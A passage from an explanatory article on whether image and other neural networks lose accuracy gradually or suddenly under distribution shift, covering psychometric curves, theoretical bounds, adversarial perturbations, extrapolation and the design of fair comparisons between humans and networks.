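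An ordinary S-shaped curve can account for this fall in accuracy without a sudden drop. With ten digits, the chance level is 10%. If the threshold is at level 6 and the slope k is 1.75, the psychometric curve gives 97.4%, 86.7% and 55.0% at levels 4, 5 and 6, close to the measured 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%. However, three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve with two adjustable parameters.

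The same curve would give 99.5% at level 3 and about 13% at level 8. Almost all of the decline would happen between levels 4 and 8, while the standard deviation of the noise doubles. That is steep, but a slope of 1.75 is much closer to the gentle example in the previous section (k = 1) than to the abrupt one (k = 6).

The spacing of the noise levels also affects how sudden the decline looks. Someone who tested only the even levels would have seen accuracies of 97%, 55% and 13%, and might well have called it a collapse. Whether level 5 is only "slightly" noisier than level 4 also depends on the unit. The standard deviation of the noise rises by 25%, but its square, the power of the noise, rises by 56% (before the software clips pixels beyond black or white).

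The paper's most dramatic result is the VREx network's drop in accuracy from 64.6% to 32.1% in a single step, a relative fall of 50.3%. That network was already on the steep part of its curve at level 4. After a correction for guessing, its accuracy fell by 1.6 logits in that step, compared with 2.0 for the standard network, whose relative fall was only 13.8%. None of the other methods in Li and colleagues' tables lost more than about 2 logits in one step. The methods differ more in where the decline begins than in how steep it is.

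So "cliff" is probably the wrong word, but Li and colleagues' practical warning still holds. An S-curve is flat at the top, so an engineer who tests only small shifts learns very little about the decline that follows. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell steeply between levels 4 and 6.

Accuracy doesn't always fall in order of severity when networks are trained on both clean and strongly shifted images. Li and colleagues also trained networks this way. With noisy digits, it made the networks more robust at the milder noise levels in between. With rotated digits, it did not always help at the levels in between, and training on the strongest rotation could make networks worse at the mildest ones. Training on very dark, grainy photographs reduced accuracy on less dark photographs and even on the clean ones.

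### CLIP and a small amount of noise

Li and colleagues got a more surprising result with CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of web images. When CLIP classifies images without further training, it tends to be much more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet than other models that match its accuracy on the standard version. For the new task of classifying the handwritten digits, they kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, using clean digits. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch.

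On clean digits, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and the networks trained from scratch did equally well. At level 1, the faintest noise, CLIP was more than 40 points behind. The networks trained from scratch had almost no room to improve, so nearly all of this gap must come from a drop in CLIP's accuracy. A version of CLIP with a different design showed a similar but slightly milder pattern.

This drop looks much more like a sudden failure than the fall between levels 4 and 6, because it comes at the first step. But CLIP doesn't fail this way under every shift. On rotated digits, it was only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise was rare in CLIP's training data. Training the top classifier on some slightly noisy digits as well could improve robustness considerably.

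The result suggests that however well a large pretrained model performs on familiar tasks, it may not perform as well when reused on a new task, even if the perturbation is mild.

### New test sets and accuracy on the line

With a natural shift, researchers usually learn how much accuracy a model loses but not how the loss grows with the shift. The classic example is ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set. Taori and colleagues found that when standard models' accuracy on this set is plotted against their accuracy on the original, the points lie almost perfectly on a line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

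The straight line compares many models at a single degree of shift, whereas a degradation curve follows one model through many degrees. It means that a slightly better model on the old test will probably be slightly better on the new one. For that shift, it also rules out similar models performing very differently. It doesn't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly, because it would be just as straight if every model had lost its accuracy abruptly somewhere between the two test sets.

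Later work found conditions that reverse the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on digits whose colour was weakly linked to the right answer, and made some of the training labels wrong. The new test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. Models that were more accurate on the original distribution were also more accurate on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were.

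The same thing happened with fMoW, a real dataset of satellite images, when its labels contained errors. It did not happen when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label. Wrong labels are common in practice, so a good score on the old test is not always a reason to expect a good score on the new one.

### Portraits across eight decades

Researchers can measure accuracy step by step when data shift over time. Koebler and colleagues trained a simple network to tell male from female students in American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, then tracked its accuracy on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped severely, and had partly recovered by 1996.

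The dip in accuracy was temporary, whereas a decline in proportion to the shift would have been steady and permanent if portraits had moved further from the 1930s every year. Koebler and colleagues suggest hair as one likely reason for the dip. By about 1980, many male students wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. Three decades of other changes in portraits had little effect on accuracy, but the network probably relied on hair to tell the two groups apart.

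One of their measures accounts for this by multiplying the distance between one year's portraits and the next year's by a factor that grows when portraits with different labels look alike. The measure's correlation with the network's performance was 0.86. Unlike a plain distance, it needs labels, which are often missing once a system is in use.

### Two new hospitals

Guan and Zhou studied a more recent example using pathology images. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, had learned from 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, none of them from the hospitals in the test. As the previous section described, the images from both new hospitals were far from the reference data, but performance fell at only one.

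Guan and Zhou checked how stable this was by drawing 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital. AUC fell by between 0.23 and 0.25 in every batch from the first hospital, and stayed level or improved slightly in every batch from the second. This consistency shows that the results aren't flukes of sampling. But the batches are repeated measurements of the same two scanners and staining methods, so they don't represent 20 different degrees of shift.

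We cannot tell whether the loss at the first hospital was gradual, because there was no intermediate step between the old scanner and the new one. The question hardly matters to the hospital, since the equipment changes all at once and the whole loss arrives on the first day. The loss did at least come with a change in the model's outputs. Its predicted tumour probabilities moved towards 50% at the hospital where it did badly, and stayed well separated at the other.

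### OODBench and the problem of graded difficulty

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to grade natural pictures by how unusual they are for vision-language models. The pictures come from existing collections of everyday and street scenes, and the models answer whether a given object is in the picture. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of the object. If one of them found the match poor, the item went into a "simple" out-of-distribution group, and if both did, into a "hard" one. The rest counted as in-distribution. Here are five of the ten models (guessing gives 50%):

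| Model | In-distribution | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Most of the loss comes at the first step. Averaged over all ten models, accuracy fell 21 points from the in-distribution group to the simple group, then only 5 more from the simple group to the hard group. Lin and colleagues state that every model declines from group to group, but Qwen2.5-VL scored 4 points higher on the hard items than on the simple ones.

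The apparent sudden drop and plateau in these figures can't show how accuracy changes as the shift grows, because nobody knows how far apart the groups are. The method also selects items because earlier models struggled with them, and some of the tested models use CLIP as their image encoder. This makes a large first drop almost inevitable, much as the low scores on ImageNet-A follow from how its makers chose the photographs.

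The shape of the decline also changes with the task. On a related test using pictures with at least two labeled kinds of object, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at recognising whether objects were present fell from 81.4% to 66.6% and then to 44.2%, so the second drop was larger. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on the original questions, Gemini scored higher on the hard items (73.5%) than on the simple ones (69.4%), reversing their order.

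OODBench provides little evidence on whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. It shows that unusual or inconspicuous objects caused large losses even for models with enormous training sets, but the models it tested are several generations old, and current ones may well do better.

### Which shifts cause a proportionate decline?

The kind of shift seems to matter more than its size. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, using generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Their generator assigns an exact probability to every picture, so they could calculate the size of each shift. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

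One change altered only the mix of animals, from equal shares to shares as uneven as 70%, 20% and 10%. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%. The other change added noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 produced a divergence comparable to that of a skewed mix, but accuracy fell to about 77%. Across all the conditions, divergence accounted for only about 4% of the variation in lost accuracy.

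Even within the noise condition, the loss was far from proportional to the noise level. Accuracy fell by about 2 points at a standard deviation of 0.10 and by about 20 at 0.15, which again looks like the top of an S-curve. However, the experiment's appendix describes the shift as part of the training data, so the figures may partly reflect how well networks learn from damaged pictures, and not only how well they perform on them after training.

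In one forecasting study, larger shifts tended to go with smaller drops in performance (a rank correlation of −0.51). *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two pretrained models that predict how a series of numbers will continue, under nine shifts without retraining them. Performance held steady or improved in 14 of the 18 evaluations. The largest shifts were to off-peak periods, on which both models did better. A shift in time that did cause a failure was the smallest in its dataset by all three of the paper's measures. The performance score adjusts for how much a simple forecast from historical averages also worsens, so raw errors may have changed even where the score held steady.

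Accuracy is most likely to fall in proportion to the shift when a single perturbation removes information from the input step by step, starting from conditions like those in training, and when the score is an average over many inputs. The best examples are blur and Friedman and Chowers's generated shifts. Noise also fits, but less well, because accuracy can stay high for several noise levels and then fall steeply, though still without a clear jump.

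There is much less reason to expect accuracy to fall in proportion to the shift when the equipment, place, period or population changes. A small change can lower accuracy sharply if it affects the features that separate the categories, while even a very large one can be harmless if it leaves those features intact. A pretrained model used on a new task may also lose accuracy out of proportion to the shift, as CLIP's drop at the faintest noise shows. For these shifts, a smooth curve measured under blur can't replace a test on labeled examples from the new setting.

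## Why is the decline often gradual, and what makes it sudden?

Average accuracy falls gradually when a network's answers turn wrong at many different severities of shift. The decline becomes sudden when something makes many answers fail at about the same severity, or when the scoring method turns small declines into large ones.

### Many cliffs make a slope

Take a picture that a network classifies correctly when it is sharp, and blur it until the answer turns wrong. The severity at which this happens is the picture's critical severity, c. If the answer stays wrong at every stronger blur, the network is right at severity x only if c is greater than x. Its accuracy on a whole test set is then just a count:

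accuracy(x) = share of pictures with c > x

Pictures that the network gets wrong even when they are sharp have a critical severity of 0. The fall in accuracy between two severities is the share of pictures whose critical severity lies between them. The imaginary slope network fell from 90% to 24% over five levels, with 12% of all pictures failing between levels 0 and 1, 13% between levels 1 and 2, and 14%, 14% and 13% over the next three steps. For the cliff network, 81% of all pictures fail between levels 3 and 4. Each picture fails equally abruptly in both networks, which differ only in how spread out the critical severities are.

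Much of that spread comes from differences among the pictures, so a gradual decline is partly a property of the test set. If a factory camera photographs identical parts under a fixed lamp, the critical severities may be close together. A network whose accuracy falls gradually on varied photographs could then decline steeply on the factory's images.

### A straight boundary and random noise

Random noise also smooths the decline, because even a single picture then has no fixed critical severity. A picture is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A classifier with two categories divides this space in two. Suppose the boundary is straight and a picture lies on the correct side, at distance d from it.

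Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every number. Most of this noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary, which doesn't affect the answer. The movement directly towards or away from the boundary follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many dimensions the image has. The answer turns wrong only if the picture moves towards the boundary by more than d, so

probability of a right answer = Φ(d / s)

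Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. With d = 1:

| Noise s | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 69% | 60% |

The probability of a correct answer falls smoothly toward 50%, the chance level for two categories. It falls fastest when s is about 0.7 times d, where 92% of the answers are still right. The curve is therefore flat at first, then fairly steep, then flat again, much like the measured results for noise. Averaging over pictures at different distances spreads the decline over a wider range of s.

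If a camera fault instead pushes every picture straight towards the boundary by the same amount, all pictures at distance 1 fail at the same moment. The average curve can then be smooth only if the pictures start at different distances from the boundary.

Real boundaries bend, and a network with sixteen categories has many of them, so these percentages are not predictions for any actual network.

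### The domain-adaptation bound

Two well-known theorems limit how much accuracy or loss a shift can cost. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for classifiers with two categories. Write S for the old data, T for the new data, and ε(h) for the error rate of a classifier h. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The last two terms depend on a set of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any one classifier in the set can reach. The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the set, between how often the two disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data.

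Let h\* be the classifier whose total error is λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the new data at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the old data, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So h's error on the new data is at most its error on the old data plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ. For example, if h gets 5% of the old data wrong, ½ d(S, T) is 20 points, and λ is 2%, h gets at most 27% of the new data wrong.

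The theorem doesn't require covariate shift. If the right answers change a lot, no classifier does well on both datasets, so λ is large and the bound guarantees little. But nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why some assumption, such as a small λ, is unavoidable. Two new settings can match the same old data perfectly and still require different answers, so no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee low error in both.

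For deep networks, the bound usually gives no useful guarantee. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, attribute this to the bound's covering the worst case among all possible classifiers. Networks of the same design can vary so much that two of them may well agree on every clean picture and disagree on every slightly noisy one. The gap between their disagreement rates on clean and noisy pictures is then 100 points, so the theorem allows an error rate of 100% even when the noise barely affects the network in use.

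Rosenfeld and Garg keep the network fixed and train a second, simple classifier, the critic, to agree with it on the old data and disagree with it on the new. They calculate an upper bound on the network's error on the new data by adding the increase in disagreement between the two datasets to the old error rate, plus an allowance for sampling. The bound assumes that the network's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. In tests on 11 image datasets, one version of the bound held for 99% of shifts with ordinary training methods and was off by 15 points on average. The most accurate of the standard estimates was off by only 7 points but understated the error 70% of the time.

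Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual objective for training the critic can miss the greatest disagreement, which makes the bound too optimistic. Their replacement objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

### The Lipschitz-Wasserstein bound

The other guarantee comes closer to the idea of a decline in proportion to the shift. It uses a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is, and assumes that the expected loss on an input changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit. Such a function is L-Lipschitz. In covariate shift, where the right answers stay the same,

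change in average loss ≤ L × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs. *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) states the general rule behind this. The reasoning is simple: each loss changes by at most L times the distance its input moves, and W is the average of those distances.

Accuracy does not meet the condition, because an answer jumps from right to wrong at the boundary between categories. Some smoother losses do meet it, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists the logistic loss, a common training objective, among them. With two categories, every wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate.

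The bound is usually far too loose to predict a curve. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each moves the image by about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39 units. If the score of a straight-boundary classifier changes by 1 per unit of distance, L is at most 1, and the bound allows the loss to rise by 39. But the noise moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. For an image at distance 1 from the boundary, the average loss rises by about 0.001.

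L is also impractical to compute exactly for a deep network, because the problem is NP-hard (*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, 2025). *TRACE* (2026) instead measures how steeply the loss changes at a sample of inputs and uses a chosen quantile of those slopes as an estimate. This is sensible but doesn't provide a guarantee, since the loss could change faster at an input outside the sample.

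Koebler and colleagues prove a related limit on the error in their estimate of performance when data shift in small steps over time. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, but the performance itself can fall faster.

None of these results proves that accuracy declines gradually. Each gives only an upper bound on how far accuracy can fall, and a large bound still allows a sudden drop.

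### Attacks

An attacker can cause the kind of damage the Lipschitz bound allows. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and almost all of it is harmless to a classifier with a straight boundary. An attacker who knows the network can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to the boundary. A change designed to make a network fail is called an adversarial perturbation.

If a picture is 1 unit from the boundary, a change just over 1 unit long, straight towards the boundary, is enough to change the network's answer. Spread across the image, that is typically about 0.003 per number on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for a viewer to notice. Random noise of the same total length would have practically no chance of changing the answer. It would have to be about 388 times as long for a typical random fluctuation to move the picture 1 unit towards the boundary.

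Under attack, each picture still has a critical severity, which is its distance from the boundary. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which this distance exceeds the size of the change. Accuracy may fall smoothly when measured in small enough steps. But the whole decline can happen within a range of changes too small for people to see, so it looks sudden on a scale suited to ordinary noise or blur.

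Defences reduce the problem but don't solve it. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set. This tends to move the boundaries further from the images, but it often lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for the networks that Taori and colleagues tested. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and chooses the most common label. It has been proved that no change below a calculated length can alter the result, but the proof doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotation.

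### Shortcuts and changed rules

Many answers can also fail together without an attacker if they all depend on the same feature. For example, if nearly every dog in the training photographs wears a red collar, the network may learn to recognize dogs by the collar. This shortcut fails when a dog has no collar or the collar is hidden. Because the collars look similar, a blur strong enough to hide one will hide most of them, so the network will start getting most of these dogs wrong at about the same severity of blur.

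In the straight-boundary example, suppose that 0.8 of each picture's distance of 1 comes from the collar and 0.2 from the shape of the animal, with background noise of 0.5. With the collar, the network is right 98% of the time. Without it, the distance shrinks to 0.2 and accuracy falls to Φ(0.4), or 66%. If the cats wear the collars instead, the collar counts against the right answer, so the distance becomes −0.6 and accuracy falls to 12%, far below chance. Li and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for their noisy digits, where networks with standard training seemed to rely on small local details that noise easily destroys.

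Concept shift can be just as sudden. If an authority redefines a diagnosis on 1 January and the new definition changes the right answer for a fifth of patients, a network's accuracy can fall from 100% to 80% overnight.

A concept shift can also grow by degrees. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out exactly what happens in ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights. Treat the weights of the true rule as an arrow. At test time, a new rule applies, whose arrow is κ times as long and points at an angle θ to the old one. For inputs that all vary equally and independently, the average squared error, relative to the squared length of the old arrow and apart from random noise in the answers, is

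with no training data: κ²

with unlimited training data: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

The method always answers zero without data and learns the old rule perfectly with unlimited data, so training helps only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. If the rule turns without changing length, more training data always improve the result when the angle is less than 60 degrees and always make it worse when the angle is greater.

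Nguyen and colleagues call this a phase transition, the physicist's term for a change of behaviour at a threshold, such as freezing. The abrupt change is in whether more data of the old kind help or harm, which matters to an engineer who plans to repair a failing system by collecting more of the same data. The error itself does not jump at the threshold. After unlimited training, it is 0.27 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees. The exact threshold holds only for this simple setting, but experiments with transformers (the design behind most language models) and with image classification showed similar behaviour.

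Other writers use the term "phase transition" more loosely. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* applies it to graph networks trained with wrong labels and places the transition at around 50% wrong labels. But squared error rose only from 4.69 to 5.23 between 40% and 60% wrong labels, a small increase compared with the variation between training runs.

### What networks answer far from their training data

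Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that when a classifier can no longer use its input, its answer often drifts towards a constant. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is how common each category was in training, such as 10% for each of ten equally common categories. The drift appeared across eight datasets of images and text, several network designs and three training objectives.

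Kang and colleagues explain the decline by following the signal through the network's layers. A trained layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that mattered for the training data. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside those directions, so the signal gets weaker at each layer. By the end, the output depends mainly on the biases, fixed numbers that the network adds whatever the input, and these combine to give roughly the best constant answer.

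This mechanism helps explain a gradual decline that levels off near chance. In the straight-boundary example, halving the distance d has the same effect as doubling the noise, and a fading signal gradually reduces d. However, Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as an exception.

The drift can be useful for making networks abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten categories, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so as inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards values that favour abstaining, and the networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training.

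Networks that predict a quantity can behave differently. Many consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that such a network is made up of linear pieces and that the outermost ones continue in a straight line forever, so the prediction can grow without limit. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that infinitely wide networks of this kind can give arbitrarily large outputs after training on certain datasets. Adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard spread, keeps the expected output within a fixed limit. In small tests on curves and straight lines, the predictions of networks with this step quickly levelled off outside the training range, while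 those of networks without it continued the local trend.

How performance declines also depends on the type of unit. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) shows that networks with tanh or sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, converge to a constant output towards the edge of the training range.

These findings are compatible because inputs can become unfamiliar in different ways. Noise and rotation move an image into directions that the network's weights mostly filter out, so the signal weakens. Enlarging an input in a direction the network uses strengthens the signal, and without normalisation the output grows too.

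A bounded output can still be wrong, and the error may be harder to detect. People would notice an estimated age of 900 years, but they might miss the error if a model estimated 35 for every unfamiliar face.

### Scores that steepen the fall

Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, but squared error has no upper limit. In the graph-network experiment, where the average inputs moved by about five standard deviations, the 48- to 316-fold rise in squared error means the typical error grew about 7 to 18 times. The correlation between predictions and correct answers fell by 73% to 89%. The smallest and largest rises in squared error differed sixfold, but those two networks lost almost the same share of their correlation, 74% and 73%.

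Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, report a "cliff-shaped" collapse in squared error. They trained small transformers to continue a pattern: given several points on a line, predict another. In training, the slope and intercept lay between −1 and 1. In the tests, they lay between −σ and σ. Always answering zero would give an average squared error of 4σ²/9, which provides a yardstick:

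| σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| As a share of the error from answering zero | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 48% | 61% |

The transformer's error grows more than 4,000-fold between σ = 1 and σ = 2, but at σ = 2 it is still only 2% of the error from always answering zero. Relative to that baseline, the decline is substantial but fairly steady. It is still a real failure, because ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, makes no error at any of these settings. Part of the cause is a normalisation step at the end of the transformer that limits its output, so its predictions level off while the right answers keep growing. Removing the step and retraining did not fix the problem.

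All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gentle decline steep. If an answer has n parts, each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. The same formula applies to a task of n steps in which any mistake is fatal:

| Accuracy per part or step | 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 right | 99% | 90% | 82% | 60% | 35% |
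| All 100 right | 90% | 37% | 13% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A shift that lowers accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99% reduces the success rate over 100 steps from 90% to 37%, even though the drop looks negligible in a test of single steps.

Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption. A system that is flawless on 99 tasks in 100 and wrong at every step of the other one also has 99% accuracy per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Correcting errors also helps. If a system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, 99% accuracy per step is as good as 99.9%. Other systems do worse than the formula predicts, because one mistake leads to the next. If a network steers a car slightly towards the verge, the camera then shows a view of the road that may be missing from the training data, and the network is more likely to steer badly again. The accumulation of independent errors and this kind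 of feedback may both contribute when language models' accuracy collapses on long puzzles.

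## What makes a comparison between people and networks fair?

To compare a network's decline with a person's, researchers have to give both the same task, not just the same pictures. A network reads a digital file and chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a person looks at a screen, gets tired, and would normally answer in their own words. Each of these differences can raise or lower a degradation curve for reasons that have little to do with the ability to recognise distorted images.

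### The sixteen-category protocol

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues described the standard laboratory procedure in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds. The participant looks at a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, sees the picture for 200 and a patch of random noise for another 200, and then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. Participants who are unsure have to guess. They gave no answer in about 2% of trials, which were counted as wrong.

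The sixteen categories are everyday words such as dog, car and chair. ImageNet has a thousand labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog, but people naturally say "dog" and not "German shepherd". A test with all thousand labels would mostly measure how well people know breeds. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped ImageNet's labels under the everyday words using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. The network's answer is the everyday word whose labels have the highest total probability.

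This grouping gives networks no credit for fine distinctions, which are a large part of what ImageNet trains them to make. Adding up the labels' probabilities also favours categories with many labels. A network that gave all thousand labels the same probability would answer "dog" every time. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues average the probabilities within each category instead.

Forced choice gives a known chance level (1 in 16) and a clear score. With free naming, someone might call a blurred elephant "an animal", and the experimenter would have to decide whether that counts as correct. But a short list makes the task easier. Someone who can make out only a large grey animal can safely choose "elephant", because the list has no hippos or rhinos.

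The brief exposure and the noise mask that follows it limit feedback in the brain, where signals also travel from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Standard image networks only pass signals forwards. The brief exposure and mask also restrict the test to core object recognition, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe as our fast and seemingly effortless ability to put objects into everyday categories. This does not include recognising a particular object, such as your own bicycle in a crowded rack.

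Geirhos and colleagues tested participants in a dark room, with their chins on a rest 123 cm from a monitor whose brightness the researchers had measured. Such control matters for faint pictures. At 1% contrast, the lowest in the experiments, a picture uses only about 3 of an ordinary screen's 256 grey levels, so a reflection on a laptop could easily hide it. The researchers say they did not use online workers because they could not have checked the workers' screens, viewing angles and attention.

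The drawback was a small and uniform group of participants. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, all students aged 19 to 28, and one was an author of the paper. Each person completed up to 1,280 trials per experiment, so the results describe these few people precisely but give little information about how much people differ. Testing online workers would give a better picture of those differences, but the measurements would be noisier.

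Even this careful study did not match people and networks exactly. In the first half of the experiments, people saw pictures 256 pixels across, while the networks received only the central 224 pixels. The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so the three pretrained networks had already trained on the undistorted originals of their test pictures. This favored the networks, so it can't explain any result in which people did better.

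Later researchers changed the procedure to suit their questions. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) turned it into a game for children, who pointed at icons on a sheet of paper. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues let people look at each image for much longer.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | Li and colleagues (LAION-C) |
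|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Time to answer | 1.5 s | no limit | 2 s |
| Participants | 3 to 6 per experiment | 146 children, 9 adults | 19 students |
| Reward | pay or course credit | a book for each child | pay, with bonuses for accuracy |

### Does a brief flash handicap people?

Tests that show people a picture for only 200 milliseconds probably underestimate what people can do with a degraded picture, because they can't keep looking at it, as a driver would at a sign in the fog. The usual defence of these tests is that a network also processes the picture only once, in a single forward pass.

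Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. There is therefore no single correct exposure time for people, and researchers have to choose one that fits the ability they want to study. Funke and colleagues also doubt that forward and feedback processing are sharply distinct, because any network with feedback that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a deeper network without feedback.

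Showing people an image for only 200 milliseconds is sensible for a psychologist studying the first fraction of a second of human vision, but a poor choice for an engineer who wants to replace a lookout with a camera, because a lookout can look for longer. Experiments with rotated objects have directly tested how much the extra time matters.

If people do better than a network after a brief flash, they would very likely do better with more time too, but if the network does better, the flash might be the reason. That explanation is less plausible for a network's win on LAION-C, where people had 2.5 seconds. The single-pass argument for brief flashes is also weaker for vision-language models that reason step by step before answering, since they use many passes.

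### Prior exposure

A network's training set is a definite collection of files that somebody can search. Xu and colleagues object that people have no such set, so it isn't clear which images are out-of-distribution for a person. Geirhos and colleagues give the example that people who have never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. They argue that their participants had never seen many of the exact manipulations in the tests. This is plausible for some of the stranger ones, but everyone has looked through rain, and many people know blur from taking off their glasses.

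Networks do much better on distortions they have seen in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that beat people on one distortion but stayed near chance on another that looked similar. Models trained on web images may therefore be robust partly because they have already seen similar distortions. Li and colleagues easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a dataset of web images, by searching for the corruptions' names.

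Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a similar suspicion on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's categories. CLIP does well on these sketches, but LAION, which CLIP was trained on here, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of them, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

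This correlation could also arise if unusual sketches are harder anyway. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close matches from CLIP's training data and trained the model again from scratch. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their lists of features. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then deleted every training picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is.

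| Training data | Ordinary photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| CLIP, close matches removed | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet only (expected at the same ordinary accuracy) | 68.3% | about 14% |

Removing the close matches lowered CLIP's score on sketches by 5.4 points. That is roughly 15% of its lead over a network trained on ImageNet alone, so most of the lead must have another source.

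However, many drawings remained in the training data. CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, and perhaps combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured performance on a truly new kind of picture. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), came closer by training CLIP models on up to 57 million natural photographs with no drawings or other renditions. At every training set size, these models were much less accurate on renditions than CLIP models trained on the same number of pictures with some renditions included.

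So CLIP seems to need drawings in its training data, but not near copies of the test pictures. Most people have likewise seen thousands of drawings, but not these ones. It is therefore reasonable to compare CLIP's results on sketches with people's, though those results are weak evidence that it can handle kinds of images it has never seen. Neither study removed blurred or noisy pictures from the training data, so it remains unclear how much training on such pictures helps CLIP.

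### Children and the amount of practice

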